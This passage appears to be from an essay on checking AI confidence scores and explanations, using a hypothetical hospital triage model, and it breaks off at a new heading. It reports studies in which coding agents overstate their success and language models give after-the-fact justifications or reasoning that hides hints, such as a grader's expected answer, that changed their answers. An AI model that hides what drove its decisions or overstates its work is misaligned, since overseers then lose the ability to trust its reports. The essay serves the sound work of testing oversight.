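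Suppose the triage model's scores match the first hospital's past records exactly. The hospital's patients with asthma have an average score of 11.4, and 11.4 per cent of them died. The model passes the calibration test both overall and when the safety officer checks patients with asthma separately.

The recommendation is still unsafe, because those patients died at that rate with intensive care, and the model now sends every patient with asthma to the ward. The records contain no outcomes for such patients on a ward, so no calibration test on them could reveal the danger.

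The error would appear after launch. If intensive care accounts for the whole six points, 17.4 per cent of patients with asthma would die on the ward. Since only a tenth of patients have asthma, the hospital's overall death rate would rise by 0.6 points, and an officer who watched only the total might attribute that to a bad winter. If the ward doctors kept overruling the model for patients with asthma, their death rate would return to 11.4 per cent, and the model would look well calibrated because the doctors weren't following it. A calibration report for a risk score should therefore state which treatment the patients received.

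### Passing uncertain cases to a person

An organisation can let a system decide the cases where it has high confidence and pass the rest to a person. Guo and colleagues recommend this for automated diagnosis, and it is one way to meet Phillips and colleagues' proposed principle of knowledge limits.

The triage model doesn't report its confidence in a recommendation, but a score's distance from the threshold of 35 is a rough substitute. If the hospital deferred every score within three points of the threshold, doctors would receive ten patients per 1,000, all of whom scored 34. These are exactly the patients the model places wrongly, but the rule catches them only by luck. If the model subtracted twelve points for asthma instead of six, the same patients would score 28 and the rule would miss them. A larger error would make the recommendation appear more certain, because the confidence comes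 from the same formula as the error.

Deferral can also create unnecessary work for people. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that confidence signals from language models typically have an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, cutting a model's error rate from 25 to 5 per cent means discarding more than half of the model's valid answers. If people had to handle the discarded questions, they would spend much of their time on ones the model had answered correctly.

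To set the confidence threshold below which a doctor takes over from the model, the hospital needs to know how often she is right about the deferred cases, and whether she has time for them. Her average accuracy isn't enough, because cases that are hard for the model may be hard for her too. A doctor who is right 90 per cent of the time overall may do no better than the model on cases where its confidence is below 90 per cent.

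### Conformal prediction sets

Instead of one answer with a confidence score, conformal prediction gives a set of answers that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, the coverage. Imagine an opaque network that suggests causes of breathlessness. The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Choose a nonconformity score, which measures how badly an answer fits a case. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to that answer.
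2. Compute the score of the true answer for n past cases that the network did not see in training.
3. For coverage 1 − α, sort these scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 cases and 90 per cent coverage, this is the 90th smallest, since 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new patient, include every answer whose score does not exceed the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis to which the network assigns at least 15 per cent. For a patient to whom it assigns 70 per cent for pneumonia, 18 for heart failure and 8 for a clot in the lungs, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. For a patient with 92 per cent for pneumonia, it contains only pneumonia. A larger set indicates more uncertainty.

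The guarantee is

P( true answer is in the set ) ≥ 1 − α

and it holds even if the network's probabilities are badly calibrated. It requires the 99 past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable. If there are no ties, the new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and in 90 of them it falls at or below the cut-off. A poor network satisfies the guarantee too, but it needs larger sets to do so.

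Exchangeability fails when patients change, which could happen because of a flu epidemic, a new treatment or a move to another hospital. A model can also cause the failure itself, as the triage model does when it moves patients with asthma to the ward and changes their outcomes.

The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. A tenth of the triage hospital's patients have asthma, so sets with 90 per cent coverage could leave out the correct answer for every one of them and still meet the guarantee, provided they included it for everyone else. The hospital would have to check coverage for each group it cares about.

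Sets would be of little use for the triage model, because it has only two outcomes, survival and death. With 99 patients in typical proportions, the cut-off would be 0.82, so every set would include survival, and the set for anyone who scored 18 or more would also include death. A doctor couldn't tell from the set whether a patient's risk was 18 per cent or 40 per cent.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes a related objection, that the best way for a decision maker to use a set is "underdefined". With calibrated probabilities, a doctor can weigh how likely each diagnosis is against the harm of missing it. She can't tell from a set of two diagnoses which is more likely. The set may still be better than a single top answer at showing that several diagnoses fit the facts.

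### What people do with a confidence score

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people on an online work platform to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and a model's. Some also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of 10 it was correct on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

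Participants who didn't see the model's confidence relied on the model about as much in every case. Those who saw it chose the model more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, even if they had to hand over the case without seeing its prediction. Showing confidence helped people adjust their trust case by case.

But it didn't make their final predictions more accurate. On their own, the participants were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent, and the participants did worse than the model at every level of its confidence. When the model's low confidence led them to keep their own answer, that answer was no better than the model's. Some participants knew the person's marital status, which their version of the model lacked, but this made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores could improve decisions where people and the model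 make different mistakes. For example, a doctor who knows that past patients with asthma received intensive care has knowledge that could make their mistakes differ from a model's.

In a second experiment, nine people saw Shapley values instead of the model's confidence. They relied on the model about equally whether its confidence was high or low, as people had when given no extra information. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result is unsurprising because Shapley values don't show how often such predictions are right.

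The evidence on accuracy is more favourable for prediction sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. So varying the size of the set with the model's uncertainty helps, although this comparison doesn't show whether a set works better than a plain probability.

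People who use language models often see no confidence score and have to judge from the text how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

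The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing, and they mostly overestimated the models on the multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

People thought the model was more likely to be right when its explanation opened with "I am sure" than with "I am somewhat sure", and least likely when it opened with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This second result was simulated from existing responses, and the study used models that are now old and participants who mostly lacked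 expertise in the subjects. As in the census experiment, people's own answers did not become more accurate.

### Confidence stated by language models

Commercial language models often don't give users access to their internal probabilities, so the practical option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Answers were judged by Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25 per cent confidence gets an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, close to the one human tester's 0.105, but five of the models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini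 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, with 0.367.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the lowest Brier score as the best calibration, which is not quite right because the score also rewards correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was in fact underconfident on all four types of question. For an overseer, that is a safer fault than overconfidence, though it leads to more deferrals.

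Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a chart-reading quiz in which Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 97.8 per cent but got 84.3 per cent of the answers right. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on average, with 97.9 per cent confidence and 97.1 per cent accuracy. On harder questions, with the evidence scattered among irrelevant documents, six leading models got between 67.5 and 80.5 per cent right, and Sánchez reports that they were as confident when wrong as when right. He works alone at a small company, and his own audit found that several of his conclusions depend on how the automatic grader scored the answers.

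Confidence scores may be improving on some tasks. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), language models judged whether a text was faithful to its source. Newer commercial models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better than older models' did, at least with the prompts the researchers used.

### Confidence stated by agents

Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a file editor or a web browser, are much more overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave coding agents 100 software tasks. They then had the same models review the finished work and estimate the probability that it was correct:

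| Model | Average estimate (%) | Actual success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61 | 27 |

If a company automatically accepted these agents' work when the estimate was high and sent the rest to human reviewers, it would let through a lot of faulty code. Agents also misjudge their chances of success before they start. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that every model overestimated its success on command-line tasks, by 13 to 41 percentage points. The models gave lower estimates on the harder of two test sets, but their actual success fell by more.

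Confidence is harder to estimate for tasks with many steps because errors accumulate. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds only 67 per cent of the time. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, argue that methods designed for single answers can't handle this accumulation or the uncertainty that external tools add, so they estimate confidence from the whole record of an agent's steps. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that calibration also depends on the type of tool, so the results of a calibration check on one kind of task may not apply to another.

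Recalibration solves only part of the problem. When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, and their AUC was only 0.58. A reviewer would have learned that about a third of the work was sound, but little about which third. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, treats agents' confidence as useful for ranking cases, though not as a probability until someone recalibrates it. Users would have to test whether that holds for their particular agent.

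Changing the instructions can help. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. In one case, the agent gave a faulty one-line fix 85 per cent under the standard instructions. When told to look for bugs, it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix 25 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though with only 100 tasks the rise could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction mainly lowered all the estimates by a similar amount. Looking for bugs first cost more than twice as much per task.

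Developers can also train agents to estimate their chances of success more accurately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a small model in simple text-based environments, rewarding it when its stated confidence matched the outcome of the task. The agent became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, and its success rate did not fall, but it became no better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. An overseer could use such an agent's confidence to decide which tasks to give it, but would still have to check the finished work.

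## Checking that an explanation is true to the system

Explanations are harder to check than confidence scores, which an analyst can compare with what later happened to the patients. Anyone can check an explanation of the triage model against its formula, but an opaque model has no readable formula, so researchers have to test its explanations indirectly. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues observed that measures of decision accuracy were well established, while researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. Many of these now exist, but they sometimes give conflicting results.

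### Scrambling the model's weights

A sensible first test is to replace a neural network's weights with random numbers, which can quickly rule out a bad explanation method. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the network has learned, so the explanations should change when the weights are replaced. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier.

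They scrambled each network one layer at a time, starting from the output, until all its weights were random. After each step they compared the new map with the original, both by visual similarity and by whether the two maps ranked the pixels in the same order. The results fell into three groups:

- Plain slopes passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses slopes from one of the network's last layers. Their maps changed as the weights did.
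- Guided backpropagation failed. This method computes slopes but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. A combination of it with Grad-CAM failed too.
- Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers of scrambling, but the signs of the shares had changed, so the rank correlation fell to about zero once signs counted. Someone judging by eye would have missed this.

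A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

Maps from the failing methods look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using any model. The hospital's equivalent would be software that lists whatever is abnormal in a patient's record. Its output, such as "Over 75, low blood pressure, asthma", would look like an explanation but stay the same if someone replaced all the triage model's points with random numbers.

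Passing the test proves only that the explanation depends on the weights. Software that mixed up the points for age and asthma would pass, since its output would change whenever the points did. Failing isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. A photograph of a single bird contains little else for any method to highlight. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

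The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a complementary test, in which the tester makes a change that does not affect the model's behaviour. The explanation should not change either.

### Deleting the inputs said to matter

If an explanation names the inputs that produced an output, deleting them should change the output. Two common measures are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

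where R is the set of inputs that the explanation names and s is the model's support for the output in question. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the support collapses without R, and low sufficiency, because R alone is enough to maintain it.

For the example patient's recommendation, s is 1 for the ward and 0 for intensive care, and a feature is "deleted" by recording it as absent. The explanation "because of her asthma" scores perfectly on both measures. Without asthma, the system recommends intensive care, so comprehensiveness is 1. With asthma alone, it still recommends the ward, so sufficiency is 0. "Because of her low blood pressure" is a bad explanation, and its comprehensiveness is 0. But its sufficiency is also 0, a perfect score, because the system recommends the ward for a patient with only low blood pressure too. A supplier who reported only sufficiency could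 therefore present either explanation as faithful.

A third measure, infidelity, uses the size of the shares to predict how far the score will fall, then averages the squared differences between the predicted and actual falls. The table compares the example patient's Shapley values (13, 17 and −6) with the effects of changing each input on its own (18, 22 and −6).

| Deleted | Actual fall | Predicted by Shapley values | Predicted by single-change effects |
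|---|---|---|---|
| age | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| blood pressure | 22 | 17 | 22 |
| asthma | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| age and blood pressure | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| age and asthma | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| blood pressure and asthma | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| **Infidelity, one deletion** | | **16.7** | **0** |
| **Infidelity, two deletions** | | **16.7** | **33.3** |

The single-change effects win if the tester deletes one input at a time, and the Shapley values win if the tester deletes two.

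Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute the conflict to choices that the idea of faithfulness leaves open: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. In their view, the use of the explanation has to justify these choices. For example, a ward doctor who suspects one wrong entry in a record needs an explanation that does well on single deletions. Shanklin and colleagues also considered a bank's proposed procedure for the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, and found that this setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others unresolved.

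The tester must also choose what replaces a deleted input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on this choice. Blanking out part of an image can also create an unrealistic input, like the impossible patients in sensitivity analysis. One remedy, "remove and retrain", is to train a new model without the deleted inputs, but this requires access that a hospital may not have. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that deletion tests may be unfair to some attribution methods because the deletions remove different amounts of information.

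Passing some tests is little evidence that an explanation is true to the system. Sarpong and Commey point out that every method that satisfies completeness automatically passes a test of whether the shares add up to the right total. Assigning all 24 of the example patient's points to her blood pressure would pass too. Developers can also optimise explanations for a particular test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches directly for rankings that score well when software deletes or restores pixels in order of importance, and acknowledges that such scores can be sensitive to the test's settings. A high score from this search is weak evidence that the ranking would pass a different test.

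Recent tests of attribution methods inside language models have had modest results. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, SHAP's scores for 116 features correlated at about 0.26 with the features' measured importance and at close to zero with the direction of their effects. The weights of a simple linear classifier correlated better with direction, at 0.41.

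### Planting a shortcut

Deletion tests provide no known correct answer to check an explanation against. A tester can create one by planting a shortcut in the training data and seeing whether the explanations reveal it. The hospital could add a meaningless code to past records, mostly those of patients who died, and train a copy of the model on them. Changing the code would show whether the copy relies on it. If explanations also flagged the code in a second copy, trained on clean records, those would be false alarms.

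Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put a hospital tag on images of children before puberty. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed the prediction to the class linked to it more than 85 per cent of the time, and as clean if it did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

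The results for the tag on hand X-rays are similarities between pairs of maps, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high:

| Comparison | Plain slopes | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
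| The two models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

SmoothGrad averages the slopes over several noisy copies of the image. The first two rows show that all four methods point to the tag when the model uses it, but almost as strongly when the model ignores it. In the third row, where the method is given no tag, three methods produce different maps for the two models. This is little help to a doctor who has only one model and sees no tag on the image. All four methods did poorly with the blurred background.

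Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. When participants didn't know which shortcut to look for, none of the explanations led them to reject the faulty models conclusively. When they did know, the only method that worked was a test of whether the model responds to a concept the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure, but found that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts.

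The most detailed recent test is less encouraging. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) trained three sets of networks to tell cats from dogs. The first set was trained on images with a faint watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, the second on images with the watermark on half of each, and the third on images without it. The first set's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal, which shows that these networks had learned to rely on it.

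All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever set of networks they explained. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue or noise in training accounted for 2 to 3 per cent. Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour scale, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and trained new networks. These were about as accurate as the earlier ones, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

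This is strong evidence against using such maps to find shortcuts, but weaker evidence that the maps are false. A watermark can still affect a network trained without watermarks, and the AUC of those networks did drop slightly on watermarked images. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether each share was positive or negative, and in the weight-scrambling study those signs were the part of integrated gradients that depended on the model.

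Maps also tend to miss a shortcut when the image doesn't contain it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the pictures, and it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, although the missing patch had caused the error.

Methods that look for recurring concepts across many cases have done better. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds, four of which the classifiers learned as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three, described the fourth too vaguely (as a continuous sound instead of wind) and raised no false alarms. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut in a share of the images that rose in steps from 0 to 100 per cent. As the classifier came to rely on the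 shortcut, its performance on clean images fell, and so did the importance that the paper's method gave to real concepts. The correlation between the two was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. For an older method, it was negative. Both papers tested their own methods, so the results need independent replication.

A tool that finds every planted shortcut might still miss a natural one. Testers know what they planted, and they can easily recognise tags and watermarks as irrelevant. They would be less likely to suspect asthma, because it is a real medical condition.

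### Comparing several methods

Many practitioners run more than one explanation method and hope for agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used several methods, and 21 of whom had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared less about the exact values than about which inputs came top, in what order and with what sign. One measure based on their answers is

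feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

Dividing the example patient's score among the features ranks blood pressure first, while dividing her recommendation ranks asthma first. So feature agreement at k = 1 is zero, even though both divisions are correct.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked regions similarly (rank correlation 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, showed almost no agreement (0.001). The methods also tended to disagree more on more complex models. The researchers then showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86 per cent of responses, practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking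 a favourite method, or did not know.

When methods disagree, the overseer should therefore find out what each one measures and run the model on altered inputs. Agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are correct, since all five methods in the watermark study agreed with one another and were still useless for finding the shortcut. Related methods also tend to change together, so three slope-based maps that agree are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) trained image models so that their slopes would focus on the right part of the picture. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use slopes, improved in a similar way, but LIME, SHAP and a deletion method improved less, and less consistently.

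Developers can also build systems whose explanations mislead on purpose.

### Asking people to predict the output

The last check is whether explanations help their intended users predict what the model will do. The tester shows these users some cases with explanations, then asks them to predict the model's output on new cases. A control group does the same without explanations, because people may guess correctly from common sense. If the group given explanations predicts no better than the control group, the explanations haven't helped them understand the model's behavior.

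Suppose doctors learn from the example patient's Shapley values that age adds 13 points, low blood pressure 17 and asthma −6, starting from 10. They would correctly predict the recommendation for every patient in the hospital, but they would get the scores of half the patients wrong by five points, because the Shapley values don't show the extra points for the combination separately. The tester should therefore ask the doctors to predict the score as well as the recommendation, and include patients close to the threshold. Even perfect predictions would not prove that the doctors know how the model works.

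### The case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this whole effort is misdirected. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would itself be a readable model and make the black box unnecessary, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matches the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which.

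Rudin cites COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, to show that an explanation can match a model's predictions without describing how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

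Complicated models also make data-entry errors more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 entries. If people mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is as accurate as COMPAS. She suspects that such models are rare partly because companies can't easily charge for a rule short enough to fit on a card.

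Her claim that explanations must be wrong applies best to explanations that imitate the whole model. A narrower explanation can be incomplete and still true. For example, "Without asthma, she would have gone to intensive care" covers only one patient, but it is exactly right about that patient, and anyone who can run the model can check it.

### Accuracy, images, text and readers

Krishna and colleagues give the usual reply to Rudin, that deep neural networks often outperform simpler models. Rudin's claim mainly concerns tables of meaningful data, such as age and blood pressure, which makes it narrower than her critics sometimes suggest. In her work on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and led to larger improvements.

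Much of this evidence comes from her own projects, and 1 per cent can matter. In the triage hospital, it would be ten patients per 1,000, as many as the model misplaces. But a hospital with tabular records can ask a supplier to build both types of model and compare them on the same patients, without having to settle the general dispute.

Rudin's case is weaker for images and text. She concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. These forms usually fall short of a readable model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier whose design reveals how much each patch of the picture contributed. The paper still checks the resulting maps with the weight-scrambling test, and they did change substantially.

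For text, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes two conditions for a faithful attribution. The relevance scores must predict what happens when someone alters the input, and the alterations must be of a kind used in training, such as masked passages. A model that met both conditions would give an overseer more reliable attributions, but nobody could read its parameters as they can the triage formula.

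It is also uncertain whether people can use the models they can read. Rudin cites the rule that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, which favours short models. But Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. Even the triage model, which has only five terms, is easy to misread.

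Rudin's advice seems right for problems like the hospital's. A readable model needs no separate explanation that could misrepresent it, so the hospital could skip every check except the one that involves people. The model may still be wrong, but anyone who suspects the asthma term can look at it.

### Moving beyond explainable AI

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by 49 researchers, also rejects post-hoc explanations as a way to earn users' trust, but proposes a different remedy. It focuses on deep neural networks and language models and excludes intrinsically interpretable models. Its central argument is that any explanation of these systems that most users can understand is too simple to be faithful.

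Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts test and certify what a system does, much as doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades based on clinical trials without fully understanding how it works. They also call for firmer scientific foundations for claims about AI, systems adapted to particular groups of users, and continued study of models' internals by specialists. They accept that explanation tools can help developers find faults.

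The dilemma is serious for anyone who wants to explain a whole network to a patient, but less so for an overseer who needs only a narrow answer to a specific question. The comparison with paracetamol also depends on the quality of the trials. The triage model would have passed certification based on the hospital's old records, just as it passed the calibration check. Experts would need a reason to follow patients with asthma on the ordinary ward, and the six points in the formula would give them one.

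## Explaining language models and agents

Suppose the hospital replaced its triage formula with a language model that reads the admission notes and recommends the ward or intensive care. The overseer could no longer look up an asthma term, but she could ask the model for its reasons. She might also be able to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Specialists in mechanistic interpretability could also measure the model's internal states.

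These sources differ in whether they offer a rationale, meaning what actually affected the decision, or only a justification.

### Asking the model afterwards

The doctor asks why the example patient should go to the ward, and the model replies that she is stable and that the ward can monitor her. This may well be true, but the model generates the reply as it generates any other text, by continuing the conversation, which now includes the recommendation. The reply doesn't have to draw on whatever produced the recommendation.

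An experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows that a model's stated reasons for a choice can differ from what caused it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which people reasonably disagree, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then posed the same choice again, but wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, committing it to the option it had rejected. In 88 per cent of cases, the model argued for that option. Because the researchers had made the choice, the model's argument could only be a justification after the fact.

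When they inserted a factual error or an obviously mistaken choice instead, the model argued for it only 3 per cent of the time. In nearly all the other cases it corrected the mistake or stopped. That is somewhat reassuring for a doctor, but placing a patient is often a matter of judgement, and on such matters the model produced arguments for either side.

The accounts a model gives afterwards are sometimes connected to what happened inside it. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues planted a concept such as lightning in the model's internal state, told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and started its reply for it with a statement that it had detected one. The model named the right concept in most trials. Its answers can therefore draw on its internal state in some conditions, but the doctor can't tell from the wording whether a particular answer does. She should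 treat the answer as a justification until someone has checked it, for example by deleting asthma from the notes and running the model again.

### Testing the written reasoning with hints

Chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can at least affect it. To find out whether it includes the things that mattered, researchers plant an influence and look for it in the text, much as others planted shortcuts in images. The test has four steps:

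1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer and its reasoning.
2. Give it the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. If the answer changes to C, count the hint as having influenced the model. Set all other cases aside.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a measure of explanation accuracy, or faithfulness:

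faithfulness rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, when they put misleading cues into prompts and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). The best-known figures come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which used six types of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases in which the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a reliable sign to an overseer that the reasoning is complete.

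Both of those models are now old. Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with published parameters, including some from late 2025 and early 2026, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. One category only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. The other five, which added text, moved the answer to the suggested option in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these:

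| What the hint claims | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 |

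The two hints at the top are the most worrying for a hospital, because they resemble what admission notes contain. A referral letter might mention that the family doctor thinks the patient will be fine on the ward, or an earlier note might record that the model already recommended the ward. Hints that suggest cheating were acknowledged most often, but few patients' notes contain anything like them.

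A chain of thought can also mention an influence without acknowledging that it affected the answer. Young's main measure used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "professor said" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the acknowledgement rate was 53.9 per cent under the main measure and 97.3 per cent under the second method. The reasoning apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Similarly, a chain of thought that mentions the family doctor's opinion, discusses the patient's blood pressure and then chooses the ward would look like an independent assessment, even if the letter had determined the choice.

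The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size was a poor predictor, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent. A hospital would therefore have to test the model it intends to use, preferably with hints taken from the kind of paperwork it handles.

These results don't show that chains of thought have become more accurate since 2025. Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39 per cent for the same model. He suggests that the gap comes from his more explicit hints, a different way of judging and possible updates to the model. He also relied on automatic judges, without a set of cases labelled by people. Some answers may have changed by chance, as they can when only the wording of a prompt changes. The test would count such cases against the model for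 not acknowledging the hint, even though the hint hadn't influenced the answer.

What an overseer can learn also depends on whether they read the reasoning or only the final answer. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt may have caused it by telling the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to explain how they reached it. Either way, a doctor who sees only the final answer would miss most of what she could have learned from the chain of thought.

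Models can also fail to mention helpful influences. In a logic-puzzle experiment by Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. An overseer needs to know about both kinds, because a model that was right about one patient because of a hint in the notes may be wrong about the next, whose notes contain no hint.

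### When the task needs written steps
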